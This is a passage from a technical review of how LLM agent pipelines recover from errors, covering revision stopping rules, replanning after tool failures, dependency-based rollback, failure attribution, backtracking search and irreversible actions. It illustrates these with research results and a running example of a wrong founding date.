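With the earlier values of 0.7 for r and 0.3 for b, the limit is 70 percent. If 60 percent of outputs are right, a third of the checker's rejections are false alarms, which is below the limit, so the system should rewrite the rejected outputs. If 90 percent are right, three-quarters of the rejections are false alarms, so the system should keep the rejected outputs or look for better evidence before deciding whether to rewrite them.

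Wu and colleagues turn this calculation into a stopping rule. Their system runs the checker on the same output eight times and uses the checker's known error rates to convert the votes into a value for q. It estimates r and b from up to 300 examples of outputs before and after a rewrite, with each output labeled right or wrong. It rewrites the output only while q is below the limit, for at most five rounds.

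The researchers tested the rule under normal conditions and in a stress test that gave the rewriter a corrupted copy of the problem. In one example, a charge applied every 10 minutes, but the interval in the rewriter's copy was 17 minutes. The original solution, 75 dollars, was correct but received only four of the eight votes. The rewriter solved the corrupted problem correctly and answered 40 dollars, which the checker wrongly accepted with six votes. A pipeline stage faces a similar problem when it rewrites a company history from notes that give the wrong founding year.

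Under normal conditions, rewrites by Qwen2.5-3B repaired 42 percent of wrong solutions and broke 2 percent of right ones, so the limit on q was 95 percent. In the stress test, they repaired 32 percent of wrong solutions and broke 79 percent of right ones, which lowered the limit to 29 percent. For a solution with a 75 percent chance of being right, another rewrite would raise that chance by 9 percentage points under normal conditions and lower it by 51 in the stress test, so no fixed number of rounds would suit both.

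The table shows the percentage of problems solved. The cautious rule in the last column needs no estimates of r and b. It keeps the best version so far and replaces it only if a new one wins at least five more of the eight votes.

| Test | No rewriting | Five rounds for every solution | Calculated rule | Cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, normal | 74.0 | 87.5 | 84.5 | 81.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, corrupted problem | 70.0 | 11.6 | 72.2 | 74.2 |
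| Llama-3-8B, corrupted problem | 80.3 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 79.3 |

In the stress test with Qwen2.5-3B, the calculated rule did 60.6 points better than five fixed rounds, but most of this gain does not require the calculation. The fixed loop rewrote every solution five times, even if the checker had accepted it. Stopping when most votes were favourable solved 69.0 percent of the problems, 3.2 points fewer than the calculated rule. The rule's small lead over no rewriting could be due to chance.

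The calculated rule failed with Llama-3-8B because that model accepted right and wrong solutions at nearly the same rate, 39 and 36 percent. Its votes therefore carried almost no information, and the estimate of the checker's error rates was also badly wrong. The cautious rule avoided the collapse because random votes seldom give a new version a lead of five, but under normal conditions it gave up about half of the gain from five rounds.

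These models are all small and old, and few real rewriters will face problems as badly corrupted as those in the stress test. But the calculation applies to any model if a designer can measure its r and b. A program can label maths examples by comparing answers, but for a company history, a person would have to judge a few hundred drafts before and after rewriting, and repeat this if a new model or type of document changed the rates.

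## Replanning during the task

A revision loop rewrites one output but keeps the steps in the same order. Sometimes the problem lies outside the output, as when a website is offline or a search finds no material for a planned section. The system then has to decide whether to keep its remaining steps.

### Retrying, repairing and rebuilding

Suppose an agent is writing the history of the bicycle-parts firm, and its notes already give the founding year as 1978 instead of 1987. Four steps remain:

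1. Search the local newspaper's archive for reports of the firm's opening in 1978.
2. Write the section on the founding from those reports.
3. Search for the firm's main products.
4. Write the section on the products.

The archive search finds nothing. The agent can respond in three ways:

| Response | What the agent does next | What it keeps | What it discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | Runs the same search again | The notes and all four steps | The empty result |
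| Repair | Searches a trade magazine from 1978 instead | The notes and steps 2 to 4 | Step 1 |
| Rebuild | Plans a history organised by product, with one sentence on the founding | The notes | All four steps |

The search failed because the firm did not exist in 1978. Retrying, repairing and rebuilding all keep that year, so none of them fixes the error. A retry works if the archive was briefly offline, a repair works if the newspaper never covered the firm, and rebuilding makes sense if no source describes the opening at all.

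Replanning can preserve a false belief because the planner treats the notes as facts and decides only what to do next. It can attribute the empty result to a gap in the archive. To correct the year, the agent would have to treat the result as evidence against its own notes and reopen a finished step. In the failed runs described earlier, agents that replanned usually left the faulty state in place.

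### Noticing that something has failed

In *When Tools Fail*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents respond to a failed tool. Their program intercepted a tool call and returned either an error message or a wrong answer in the correct format, such as a negative number of items in stock. Some faults disappeared when the agent retried. Others persisted, so the agent had to find another route, or stop if there was none. The table shows how often, on average, nine models responded suitably after a prompt warned them that tools might fail.

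| What the tool returned | Fault disappears on a retry | Fault persists |
|---|---|---|
| An error message | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| A wrong answer in the correct format | 27.7% | 17.6% |

The models were good at retrying after an error message but much worse at finding another way to do the task. When a tool returned a plausible wrong answer, they often didn't notice that they needed to do either. The warning made a large difference. When the wrong answers were temporary, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 43 percent of the tasks with the warning and 7 percent without it, compared with 71 percent when all the tools worked. A false date in an agent's own notes may be even harder to notice, because the agent isn't looking at a new result when it uses the date.

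### A replanner for ocean data

OceanMind, which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OceanMind*, describe, answers questions about ocean temperature, currents, oxygen and other conditions. A planning model chooses among 63 written procedures and 125 software tools, and writes a workflow for each question. An ordinary program then runs the workflow. If something goes wrong, the system replans as follows:

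1. The program detects one of three failures: a tool fails while running, newly written code returns an invalid result, or a step leaves a later one without an input it needs.
2. It sends the planner the failed step, the error message, the previous plan and the results of the completed steps.
3. The planner writes a repaired workflow, provided that it has attempts left and can still answer the original question.
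4. The program puts the new workflow through the same checks as the first. It confirms that the tools exist, that their inputs are valid, that every reference leads to a result, and that the workflow covers the right data.
5. It runs the new workflow, which can use the stored results of earlier steps.

If the planner can't produce a valid repair, OceanMind reports the failure instead of writing an answer without evidence. In the tests, it could make at most two repair attempts.

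For example, a workflow might load oxygen measurements for the sea floor, find periods of low oxygen, map their severity and calculate regional averages. If the mapping step fails, the planner can replace that step and keep the loaded data and the list of periods. This saves computation, but if the loaded oxygen values were incorrectly low, the repaired workflow would use them again. None of the three failure types covers a wrong value in a valid format, which is the fault that agents in the tool experiment handled worst.

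OceanMind answered 91.2 percent of 240 questions acceptably, compared with 64.2 percent for an agent loop with the same model and tools. Replanning probably explains little of this difference, because the agent loop could also make two repair attempts and lacked OceanMind's written procedures and separate planning stage. Zhang and colleagues report that OceanMind passed 27 of 32 time-series questions on the first attempt and 28 after retries. On map questions, it passed 47 of 52 at first and 48 after retries. An agent loop with another model, Qwen3 Max, passed 19 of the same map questions at first and 32 after retries, so retries helped more when the first attempts were worse.

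### Writing the whole workflow in advance

An agent loop can adapt at every step without writing a plan. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with its opposite on 650 business procedures involving services such as Slack, Jira and Salesforce. Each procedure had about five sets of inputs and conditions.

In the whole-workflow setting, the model wrote a complete program, including any branches, loops and error handling, before it saw a specific input. The program then ran on every input without calling the model again. In the step-by-step setting, the model saw the input, made one tool call, read the result and chose the next call. The table gives averages for 31 models.

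| Tool calls in the procedure | Whole-workflow accuracy | Step-by-step accuracy | Whole-workflow runs that could not be scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 18.8% | 45.2% | 60.9% |
| 3 to 5 | 14.2% | 47.3% | 69.3% |
| 6 or more | 8.3% | 46.6% | 82.0% |

Half of the accuracy score depends on whether the run makes the required changes, such as creating the right record, and no unwanted ones. The other half is the average of five yes-or-no checks: whether the run uses the right tools, gives them the right inputs, calls them in the right order, follows the right branch and avoids unexpected failures. Order matters because a company may, for example, require approval before a payment. But an agent that makes an extra call to recover from a problem can lose marks even if the outcome is right.

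Runs that could not be scored received zero, and most of these involved an invalid workflow. Without them, whole-workflow accuracy is about 48, 46 and 46 percent for the three lengths, close to the step-by-step results. Accuracy therefore declines with length mainly because it is difficult to write a long workflow that runs. One wrong reference can invalidate a whole workflow, while a step-by-step run that breaks off still gets credit for what it has done. However, the valid workflows probably came disproportionately from stronger models and easier procedures, so these figures do not show that the two approaches are equally good.

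Only 6.2 percent of whole-workflow runs by Claude Opus 5 with thinking, the strongest model tested, were invalid and could not be scored. Its accuracy was 59.9 percent with whole workflows and 68.4 percent step by step. On a stricter measure, which requires both the changes and the final output to be correct, it scored 32.3 percent with whole workflows and 55.3 percent step by step. Invalid workflows can't explain most of that 23-point gap.

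The two settings differ in more than the chance to adapt. The step-by-step model also sees the specific input, but this alone seems to matter little. When Liu and colleagues showed six models the input before the models wrote a whole workflow, average accuracy fell by 0.2 points. In another test, six models built the workflow one piece at a time, and a program checked each piece without running it. Their average accuracy rose by 10 points, although they saw neither the input nor any results. Some of the step-by-step advantage may therefore come from making smaller decisions and having their form checked immediately.

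A whole workflow also differs from a fixed pipeline of language models because no model reads the results once the workflow starts, whereas each stage of a pipeline can respond to the text it receives. The benchmark therefore measures how much performance is lost by deciding everything in advance, which is a stricter limit than fixing the order of the stages.

Working step by step took 15 to 35 times as many model calls, partly because each whole workflow served about five inputs. For Claude Opus 5 with thinking, a workflow took one call and about 1,400 output tokens, while a step-by-step run took 3.7 calls and about 400 output tokens. The step-by-step approach would therefore produce less text for a procedure that runs only once, but it could still cost more because these figures exclude the text the model rereads in each call.

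### Tests with and without replanning

Liu and colleagues also let eight models revise their whole workflows. After each trial run, the model received a record of the tool calls, results and errors, then rewrote the workflow. Three rounds raised accuracy by an average of 6.2 points and required up to three extra model calls per procedure. The gain was almost the same on inputs the models had not used for feedback.

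For the three models the researchers examined more closely, 93 percent of the gain came from turning invalid workflows into valid ones. Giving these models only the error messages from a check before execution produced about three-quarters of the gain. Most of the benefit therefore came from fixing badly specified tool calls, which requires no information about what happened during execution. The models also revised their workflows between runs, so the test provides little evidence about replanning during a task.

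*SHarP* (2026), which examines what each part of an agent's software contributes, switched off replanning in an agent and left the rest unchanged. The agent normally replans at regular intervals while it works on shopping tasks. Without replanning, its average match rate on 50 tasks was 68.0 percent, and it used 367,000 tokens per task. If replanning made no difference to the match rate, a result at least this extreme would occur about 3 percent of the time (p = 0.028).

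The agent achieved a match rate of 72.5 percent using 285,000 tokens when a different feature, a strategy for handling shopping costs, was switched off. That feature had no detectable effect on the match rate (p = 0.507), so 72.5 percent is a rough estimate of the complete agent's match rate. By this comparison, replanning added four or five percentage points. It may also have saved tokens by steering the agent away from unproductive work, although removing the cost strategy could account for part of the token difference. The agent attempted each task only once, so the size of both effects is uncertain.

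### When to repair, rebuild or give up

Replanning too often can also do harm. If other people have already acted on a plan, every change creates work for them. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, turns this into a calculation. Tewari's term "replan" corresponds to "rebuilding" in the bicycle example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Tewari's example |
|---|---|---|
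| n | Steps left in the plan | 30 |
| d | Share of these steps that the damage affects | 0 to 1 |
| V | Value of the best plan still available | 40 |
| W | Value of giving up, for instance by passing the task to a person | 20 |
| c_R(d) | Cost of making a repair | 6d^1.2 |
| Δ(d) | How much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one | 8d^1.5 |
| c_P | Cost of making a new plan | 3 |
| δ_R(d) | Amount a repair changes the plan, per step | 0.25d |
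| δ_P | Amount a new plan changes it, per step | 0.8 |
| σ | Cost to others of each unit of change | Varies |

Each response loses part of the value V:

loss from repairing = c_R(d) + Δ(d) + σ × n × δ_R(d)

loss from rebuilding = c_P + σ × n × δ_P

loss from giving up = V − W

The agent should choose the option with the smallest loss. The loss from repairing grows with the damage, while the loss from rebuilding stays the same, so there is at most one level of damage at which the agent should switch from repairing to rebuilding. The next table applies the formulas to three amounts of damage, first when changes cause others no loss and then when σ is 0.25.

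| Steps affected | Repair, σ = 0 | Rebuild, σ = 0 | Repair, σ = 0.25 | Rebuild, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 of 30 | 1.6 | 3 | 2.0 | 9 |
| 15 of 30 | 5.4 | 3 | 6.4 | 9 |
| 24 of 30 | 10.3 | 3 | 11.8 | 9 |

When changes place no burden on others, the agent should rebuild once the damage affects about 10 of the 30 steps (d = 0.32), but when σ is 0.25, it should wait until the damage affects about 20 (d = 0.65). Giving up loses 20, so it is never the best choice here. If passing the task to a person were worth 30 instead, giving up would lose only 10. Rebuilding would lose 10.2 with σ at 0.3, so the agent should repair slight damage and give up after severe damage.

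If changes are costly enough, repairing is better than rebuilding even when the damage affects every step. Tewari calls this "stability lock-in", and it begins when σ reaches

σ_lock = (c_R(1) + Δ(1) − c_P) / (n × (δ_P − δ_R(1)))

In the example, this is (6 + 8 − 3) / (30 × 0.55), or 0.67. Unlike in the lock-in of a false founding date, the agent here knows that a better plan exists but keeps the old one because changing it would burden others too much.

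The structure of the plan determines how many steps a failure affects. In a single chain of 30 steps, where each depends on the one before, a failure affects between one step (the last) and all 30, for an average of 15.5. If the plan instead has five independent chains of six steps, the average is 3.5. With the example's costs and σ at zero, an average failure would justify rebuilding the single-chain plan but only repairing the five-chain plan. These averages are upper limits, because a perfect substitute for the failed step may leave later steps unaffected.

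An agent often doesn't know how severe the damage is. Suppose σ is 0.25, and the damage is equally likely to affect 15 or 24 steps. Without checking, rebuilding loses 9 and repairing loses 9.1 on average. If the agent checks first, it can repair when 15 steps are affected and rebuild when 24 are, for an average loss of 7.7 before counting the check itself. Checking is therefore worthwhile if it adds less than 1.3 to the loss. If the damage is certain to affect at least 20 steps, the agent should rebuild without checking.

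Tewari also considers repeated failures. If every repair makes the plan a little harder to carry out, an agent may do best to repair it several times and then rebuild it. As language models make new plans easier to produce, the burden of a change on other people becomes the main reason to keep an old plan. The basic theory assumes that a new plan achieves the best value still possible. An extension allows for the chance that replanning fails, but the theory does not model a planner with false beliefs. For example, an agent that bases its new plan on the incorrect 1978 does the extra work of replanning and still has a bad plan.

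Tewari used 1.6 million numerical evaluations to check whether the mathematics is consistent, but ran no experiments with agents. The costs in the paper's example do not come from data. For outside evidence, Tewari cites *Replan, Repair, or Edit?* by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), without fitting the theory to its results. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues cancelled flights, hotels or attractions in finished travel itineraries and compared three ways to respond.

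| Method | Success, one cancellation | Plan kept | Tokens | Success, several cancellations | Plan kept | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuild with Gemini 3.8 Flash and a constraint solver | 97.0% | 65% | 1,369 | 93.0% | 57% | 1,594 |
| Repair with a conventional planning program | 96.8% | 93% | 0 | 89.0% | 87% | 0 |
| Local edits by Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.8% | 93% | 23,469 | 67.0% | 86% | 67,631 |

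The first two rows roughly fit the theory. Rebuilding and repair succeeded equally often after one cancellation, and rebuilding did slightly better after several. But it led by only 8 of 200 cases, and the repair program ran out of time in 12. With either of two other language models, rebuilding succeeded less often than repair after several cancellations. The rebuilding method also had no instruction to preserve the original plan, so a version with that instruction might have kept more of it.

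For a single cancellation, the local edits used 17 times as many tokens as a complete rebuild, although each successful edit changed only about one item. This contradicts the theory's assumption that a small repair takes little computation. The rebuilding method used the language model only to extract the traveller's requirements, and the solver then searched for a valid itinerary.

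## Undoing a step and what was built on it

Replanning changes the remaining steps but keeps the finished ones, so a false claim in the agent's notes can remain. Rollback returns to an earlier state and discards or redoes whatever depended on the faulty step. To roll back, a system needs a saved copy of the earlier state, a record of which steps depend on which, a way to identify the faulty step, and a way to redo the affected work without changing the rest.

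### Undoing the founding date

Suppose the pipeline has finished its history of the bicycle-parts firm, with 1978 as the founding year, and then finds a photograph of the opening day dated 1987. A record of dependencies would show what has to change:

| Item | Depends on | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Founding year, in the notes | The firm's web page | Reread the page and correct the year |
| Office abroad opened in 1990, in the notes | A separate source | Keep |
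| Plan for a section on the early 1980s recession | The founding year | Plan this part of the outline again |
| Text of that section | The plan for it | Delete |
| "Twelve years" from founding to office abroad | The founding year and 1990 | Recalculate as three |
| Section on products | The product notes | Keep |

Without this record, the system would have to rerun every stage and replace even the correct section on products. If the record is incomplete and doesn't link "twelve years" to the founding year, the wrong interval stays in the text. The record also can't list what the pipeline left out because of the error, such as the firm's real early years.

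Agents can do much better when they start again from a clean state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, cite ChainSWE, a test in which coding agents fix several bugs in the same software. The agents fixed 58.9 percent of bugs when the test reset the code to a correct version before each one, but 36.5 percent when they worked on the code left by earlier repairs.

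A saved state may omit information that affects how a run continues. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then restored each state and continued it with a fixed procedure instead of a language model. The restored data matched the saved data, but the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 cases when they failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states lacked the program's position in its sequence of random numbers, which determined which calls would fail. Saving that position too removed every difference. Comparing copies would not have revealed the problem, because five copies of each state agreed with one another.

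The final scores were still the same, and a system can recover from an error without reproducing the original run exactly. Exact replay matters more to a developer who wants to know whether changing a particular step would have prevented a failure.

### DeepRewind and its predecessors

Programs recorded what their conclusions depended on long before language models. In 1977 Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman described a program for analysing electronic circuits that had to guess the state of components such as transistors. When its guesses led to a contradiction, the program used its recorded reasons to find the guesses responsible, instead of just undoing the latest one. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 stored the reasons for each belief. If a program withdrew an assumption, the system also withdrew every belief that no longer had a valid reason, and kept those that still had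 one.

Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, apply this idea to research agents and add a prediction of which conclusions will be hard to undo. Their system, DeepRewind, works alongside LangChain's Open Deep Research agent:

1. It records sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plan steps and draft fragments in a graph, with links that show what supports, contradicts or depends on what.
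2. Before the agent commits to a claim, GPT-4o predicts how the commitment would change the graph.
3. If the commitment looks too risky, DeepRewind blocks it, and the agent can look for more evidence or keep several hypotheses open.
4. As new evidence arrives, a monitor compares it with the commitments already made.
5. If reliable evidence contradicts a commitment and belief in the claim falls below 50 percent, DeepRewind retracts the commitment and marks the plan steps and draft fragments that depend on it as out of date. It keeps anything with independent support.

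The last step, which the researchers call reduced rollback, follows the links in the graph and needs no further model call. The risk in step 3 combines four numbers between 0 and 1:

risk = (κ + λ + γ) / 3 × (1 − TC)

Here κ is how much the commitment narrows the range of hypotheses, λ is the share of the evidence that contradicts the claim, and γ is the effort needed to redo the work that would depend on it. TC is the estimated chance that later research would expose a contradiction. DeepRewind blocks a commitment if the risk is above 0.35.

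Suppose the agent is about to accept 1978 with κ at 0.9, λ at 0 and γ at 0.6, which average 0.5. If later searches have a 50 percent chance of exposing a contradiction, the risk is 0.25 and the agent may commit. If the chance is 20 percent, the risk is 0.40 and DeepRewind blocks the commitment. The system is therefore more cautious about errors it doesn't expect to discover later.

Abaskohi and colleagues tested DeepRewind with four models on two sets of 100 research tasks. On average, the reports contained 3.6 percentage points more of the expected findings, and the share of their findings that matched the expected ones rose by 3.1 points. The agent took 14 percent longer. With GPT-4o as the agent, an ablation shows what each part contributed:

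| Version | Expected findings, DRBench | Expected findings, LiveDRBench | Commitments that later evidence contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 16.2% | 13.8% | 31.7% |
| Graph only | 16.3% | 13.9% | 31.5% |
| Graph and predictions, with no action taken | 16.5% | 14.1% | 30.9% |
| Rollback without blocking | 17.8% | 15.4% | 31.2% |
| Blocking without rollback | 19.0% | 16.5% | 14.5% |
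| Both | 19.6% | 17.1% | 13.1% |

Recording dependencies did almost nothing until the system acted on the record. Blocking helped about twice as much as rollback, and adding rollback to blocking gained only another 0.6 points, partly because blocking leaves fewer mistakes to undo. Rollback may matter more when an agent starts from a bad hypothesis. In a test where the agent had to start from the least plausible of five answers, later evidence contradicted 46.4 percent of the original agent's commitments and 20.2 percent of DeepRewind's, and DeepRewind also rolled back more often. But this test did not measure the effects of blocking and rollback separately.

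The table's last column is weaker evidence than the findings in the reports. An agent can score well in that column by never looking for evidence against its conclusions, and DeepRewind's monitor uses the same thresholds as the measure.

The older systems derived their beliefs by explicit rules, so they could record each reason exactly. DeepRewind relies on a language model to extract the links from text, and Abaskohi and colleagues found cases where rollback kept an outdated passage because a link was missing or had the wrong type. They did not measure how accurate the graphs were. A misreading can also enter the graph as evidence. If the agent misreads the firm's page and records that it supports 1978, DeepRewind will keep the year at least until another source contradicts it.

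### Rerunning only what changed

Finding the affected parts is easier when the work already consists of separate documents with declared inputs. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose a system of this kind, which they call execution lineage. It gives each step an identifier:

identifier = hash(instructions, inputs, identifiers of the steps it depends on)

Each step is identified by a hash, a short code computed from data. In practice, the hash changes whenever the data does. If a step's hash is unchanged, the system reuses the saved result. If an early step changes, the hashes of all the steps that depend on it also change, and the system reruns those steps. Tools that build software use a similar method to avoid recompiling files that haven't changed.

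How much work this saves depends on how finely the designer divides the task. In the four-stage bicycle pipeline, the outline, draft and edit stages all depend on the notes, so correcting one date in the notes would mean rerunning all three. If each section had its own notes and draft, the system could keep the section on products.

Rosen and Rosen tested the method on a memo about whether a health system should expand its remote appointments. They compared it with two agent loops. All three used GPT-5.2 and ran three times on each of two tasks. Each task involved a change, and one of the two loops received a description of it. In the first task, the change concerned staff recruitment, which had no bearing on the memo, so the memo should have stayed the same. In the second, someone edited the criteria for the recommendation to require that the expansion include controls on use and not increase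 the budget in its first year, so both the implementation plan and the memo needed to be updated.

| Result | Agent loop | Loop told of the change | Execution lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant change: memo left as it was | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Irrelevant change: recruitment material added to the memo | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Irrelevant change: time | 33.5 s | 55.0 s | 7.9 s |
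| New criteria: memo reflects them | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| New criteria: consistency between documents, from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| New criteria: time | 38.7 s | 31.1 s | 73.6 s |

On the second task, the loops produced equally correct memos in about half the time. But the memo no longer fully agreed with the documents behind it, which a reader who saw only the memo would not have noticed. Anyone who later used those documents would be working from outdated assumptions. Rosen and Rosen suggest that such inconsistencies could build up over many revisions, though they did not test this.

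The comparison's design favoured execution lineage. That system received a correct graph with no link between recruitment and the memo, so the model didn't have to judge whether to leave the memo alone. The loops had to work out the connections themselves, and each made a single call to update the memo, which gave them little chance to revise the other documents. A loop told to leave unaffected work alone and update every related document might do better. Still, the test shows that telling a model what has changed isn't enough to make it leave the rest alone.

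### Finding the faulty step

Both systems can work out what depends on an error, but something has to identify the error first. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a collection of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, to test how well this can be done. The task is to find the decisive error, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best accuracy was 53.5 percent for naming the responsible agent and 14.2 percent for the exact step.

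Newer models do better on the same collection. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested five existing methods on it with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the methods found the exact step in 30 to 36 percent of cases. On 1,140 longer failures, the same methods found it in only 3 to 13 percent. These runs had a median of 145 steps, 48 of them after the original error.

The researchers also propose a method that first picks out suspicious steps and then checks the instructions those steps received. If an agent correctly followed a faulty instruction, the method attributes the error to the step that gave it.

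| Failures and model | Method | Right role | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,140, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Best earlier method | 27.5% | 13.2% |
| All 1,140, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | New method | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| 200 of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | New method | 60.5% | 27.0% |
| 200 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol | New method | 64.5% | 30.0% |
| 200 of them, Kimi K3 | New method | 61.5% | 31.5% |

The figures for roles are less impressive than they look, because always naming the role most often at fault in each type of task would be right 40.3 percent of the time. Stronger models improved the results only slightly. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also found that every method it tested was much worse at identifying the step at fault than at identifying the agent.

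People also often disagree about which step caused a failure. Two annotators examining the same LongRCA failure chose the same step only 40.3 percent of the time, and 38.1 percent of their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Experts then settled the disagreements. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failure can have several reasonable explanations, so tests that accept only one answer make models look worse than they are. In the bicycle history, one person might blame the research stage for misreading the page, and another might blame the edit stage for not checking it.

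A system can't avoid the problem by always suspecting the earliest steps, because the position of decisive errors varies. They tend to come early in Who&When, according to *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026), but in 486 failed customer-service and coding runs, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) found that they often came in the middle or later. Some labels also identify the wrong part of the system. In 25 Who&When runs labeled as agent errors, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced the final answer to the surrounding software.

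In a fixed pipeline, saving every stage's answer can make it easier to find where an error began. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, did this for a planner, an executor and a critic that answered multiple-choice questions in turn. Comparing each saved answer with the correct one shows which stage introduced an error and whether a later stage repaired it. However, a pipeline in real use doesn't have the correct answer to compare against.

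Another approach is to change the suspected step and run the task again. *Diagnosis-Driven Automatic Repair for Agentic Workflow via Symbolic Inference* (2026) describes DoVer, which edits an intermediate state and checks whether the failure disappears. *Who&When Pro* instead replays the start of a successful run, inserts an error and keeps the runs that then fail, which gives 12,326 failures with a known cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that only such interventions can distinguish a step that caused a failure from one that merely came before it. They add that none of the methods they reviewed reported how closely its restored runs matched the originals.

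Even imperfect diagnosis can be useful. *AgenTracer* (Zhang et al., 2026) reports that feedback from a small model trained to find errors improved existing multi-agent systems, including MetaGPT, by 4.8 to 14.2 percent. Rollback also doesn't need the exact step, as long as it goes back far enough to remove the error. Going back further repeats some good work. When the error's location is uncertain, it is therefore safer to restart from before the suspected step, if the extra work is acceptable.

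### Searching with backtracking

A system can also go back routinely while it looks for a solution. Tree of Thoughts, a tree search method from 2023, has a model propose several next steps from a partial solution, scores them and continues from the most promising. If that branch goes badly, the system can abandon it and return to an earlier partial solution to try another.

*Caterpillar of Thoughts* (Azarmehr, Behnezhad and Ghafari, 2026) shows how much work a system can avoid by going back to an earlier step. Suppose a solution takes n steps, and each try at a step has a 50 percent chance of leading to a dead end. A system that must start over after every dead end needs 2ⁿ attempts on average. A system that can return to the last good step needs an average of 2n tries at single steps. For 20 steps, that is 40 tries instead of about a million attempts from the start.

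They also prove that the best strategy never needs to go back more than one step if the system knows how far each partial solution is from the goal. The system tries continuations until one brings it closer, then moves there. On the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers to make 24, a practical version solved 81 percent of puzzles using about 15,300 tokens per puzzle, compared with 74 percent and 19,200 tokens for Tree of Thoughts. The 81 percent figure is the better of two runs.

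The wrong founding date doesn't meet the proof's condition, because the pipeline continues for several steps before anything reveals the error. Azarmehr and colleagues show that an efficient search is still possible when the scores have small random errors, but can be impossible when the small errors are chosen to mislead.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) studies how backtracking can limit the damage from inaccurate scores given by a process verifier, which estimates how likely an unfinished text is to lead to a good result. A common method chooses each next token with a probability proportional to the model's probability times the verifier's score. With perfect scores, this produces good texts in the right proportions, but small errors in the scores can add up.

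In their example, a model writes the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a good text contains no *c*. Half the letters in the good texts should therefore be *a*. Suppose the verifier's score is 10 percent too high for any text that ends in *a*. The method then chooses *a* with probability 0.524. In a text of 100 letters, the difference is hard to notice. In a text of 10,000 letters, the expected number of *a*'s is 5,238 instead of 5,000, far outside the normal variation of about 50. The texts still contain no *c*, but they are no longer a fair sample of the good ones.

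Their algorithm, VGB, can also delete the last token. At each step, it chooses between these moves with probabilities proportional to their weights:

weight of adding a token = model's probability of the token × verifier's score for the longer text

weight of deleting the last token = verifier's score for the current text

An inflated score makes VGB more likely to add a token but also more likely to delete it afterwards. In the example, away from the two ends of the text, VGB deletes a final a 51.2 percent of the time and a final b 48.8 percent of the time, so the two effects cancel out. (The full algorithm also stays where it is half of the time, for mathematical reasons.)

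Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB produces good texts in almost exactly the right proportions if the verifier's scores are never wrong by more than a fixed factor and the system can check finished texts exactly. But the number of steps grows roughly with the square of the text's length, so a text of 1,000 tokens could take on the order of a million steps instead of 1,000. In experiments with small models, VGB gave a better balance of accuracy and variety on strings of matching brackets, but its advantage in writing Python tests was modest.

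The guarantee does not cover a verifier that scores 1978 as plausible. If a text must be free of errors and nothing later can correct the year, the true score of any text that contains 1978 is zero, so a positive score is wrong by more than any fixed factor. Backtracking can compensate for scores that are somewhat too high or low, but not for a verifier that gives dead ends a positive score.

Models can also learn to backtrack in their own reasoning. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (2026) proves, for a simple path-finding problem, that training on perfect solutions may not teach a model to leave a dead end, because those solutions contain no dead ends. With reinforcement learning, the model can try paths that fail and learn to return from them efficiently.

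### Actions that cannot be undone

All these methods undo work that the system controls. Suppose the pipeline has already emailed its history to a museum. Restoring yesterday's draft doesn't remove the email from the museum's inbox, and rerunning the pipeline may send it again. A system that redoes work therefore needs a record of which steps affect the outside world and whether they have already run.

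For such steps, a designer can provide a compensating action, which reduces or reverses the effect without erasing the event. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed this idea for databases in 1987. They divided a long transaction into smaller ones and paired each with a compensating transaction. If a later part fails, the system runs the compensating transactions in reverse order. An agent that has booked a flight and then a hotel but can't find a train from the airport to the hotel could cancel the hotel and then the flight.

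Compensation is often incomplete. The airline may charge a fee, the fare may have risen by the time the agent books again, and the cancellation itself may fail. A refund can return a mistaken payment, but an email can't be taken back once the museum has read it, and the museum may already have forwarded the history or printed 1978 on a sign. To send useful corrections, the system needs a record of who received which version and what was wrong with it.

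It is usually better to delay an irreversible action or make it reversible. An agent can save an email as a draft or hold it for ten minutes before sending, and it can move a file to a recycling folder instead of deleting it. If an action must be final, the designer can place it at the end of the pipeline, after a gate or a person's approval. That leaves as much time as possible to find the photograph from 1987 before the museum receives the wrong date.

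## Fixed pipelines compared with other arrangements

A designer can add gates, revision loops and rollback to a fixed pipeline, or choose a different arrangement from the start. Choosing a different arrangement makes sense only if the linear order itself causes much of the harm. The effect of the order is hard to measure because systems that differ in order usually also differ in their checks, what each agent sees and how many agents attempt the same work.

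### A faulty agent in three structures

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) made one agent faulty in each of six multi-agent systems and measured how much performance dropped (*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*).

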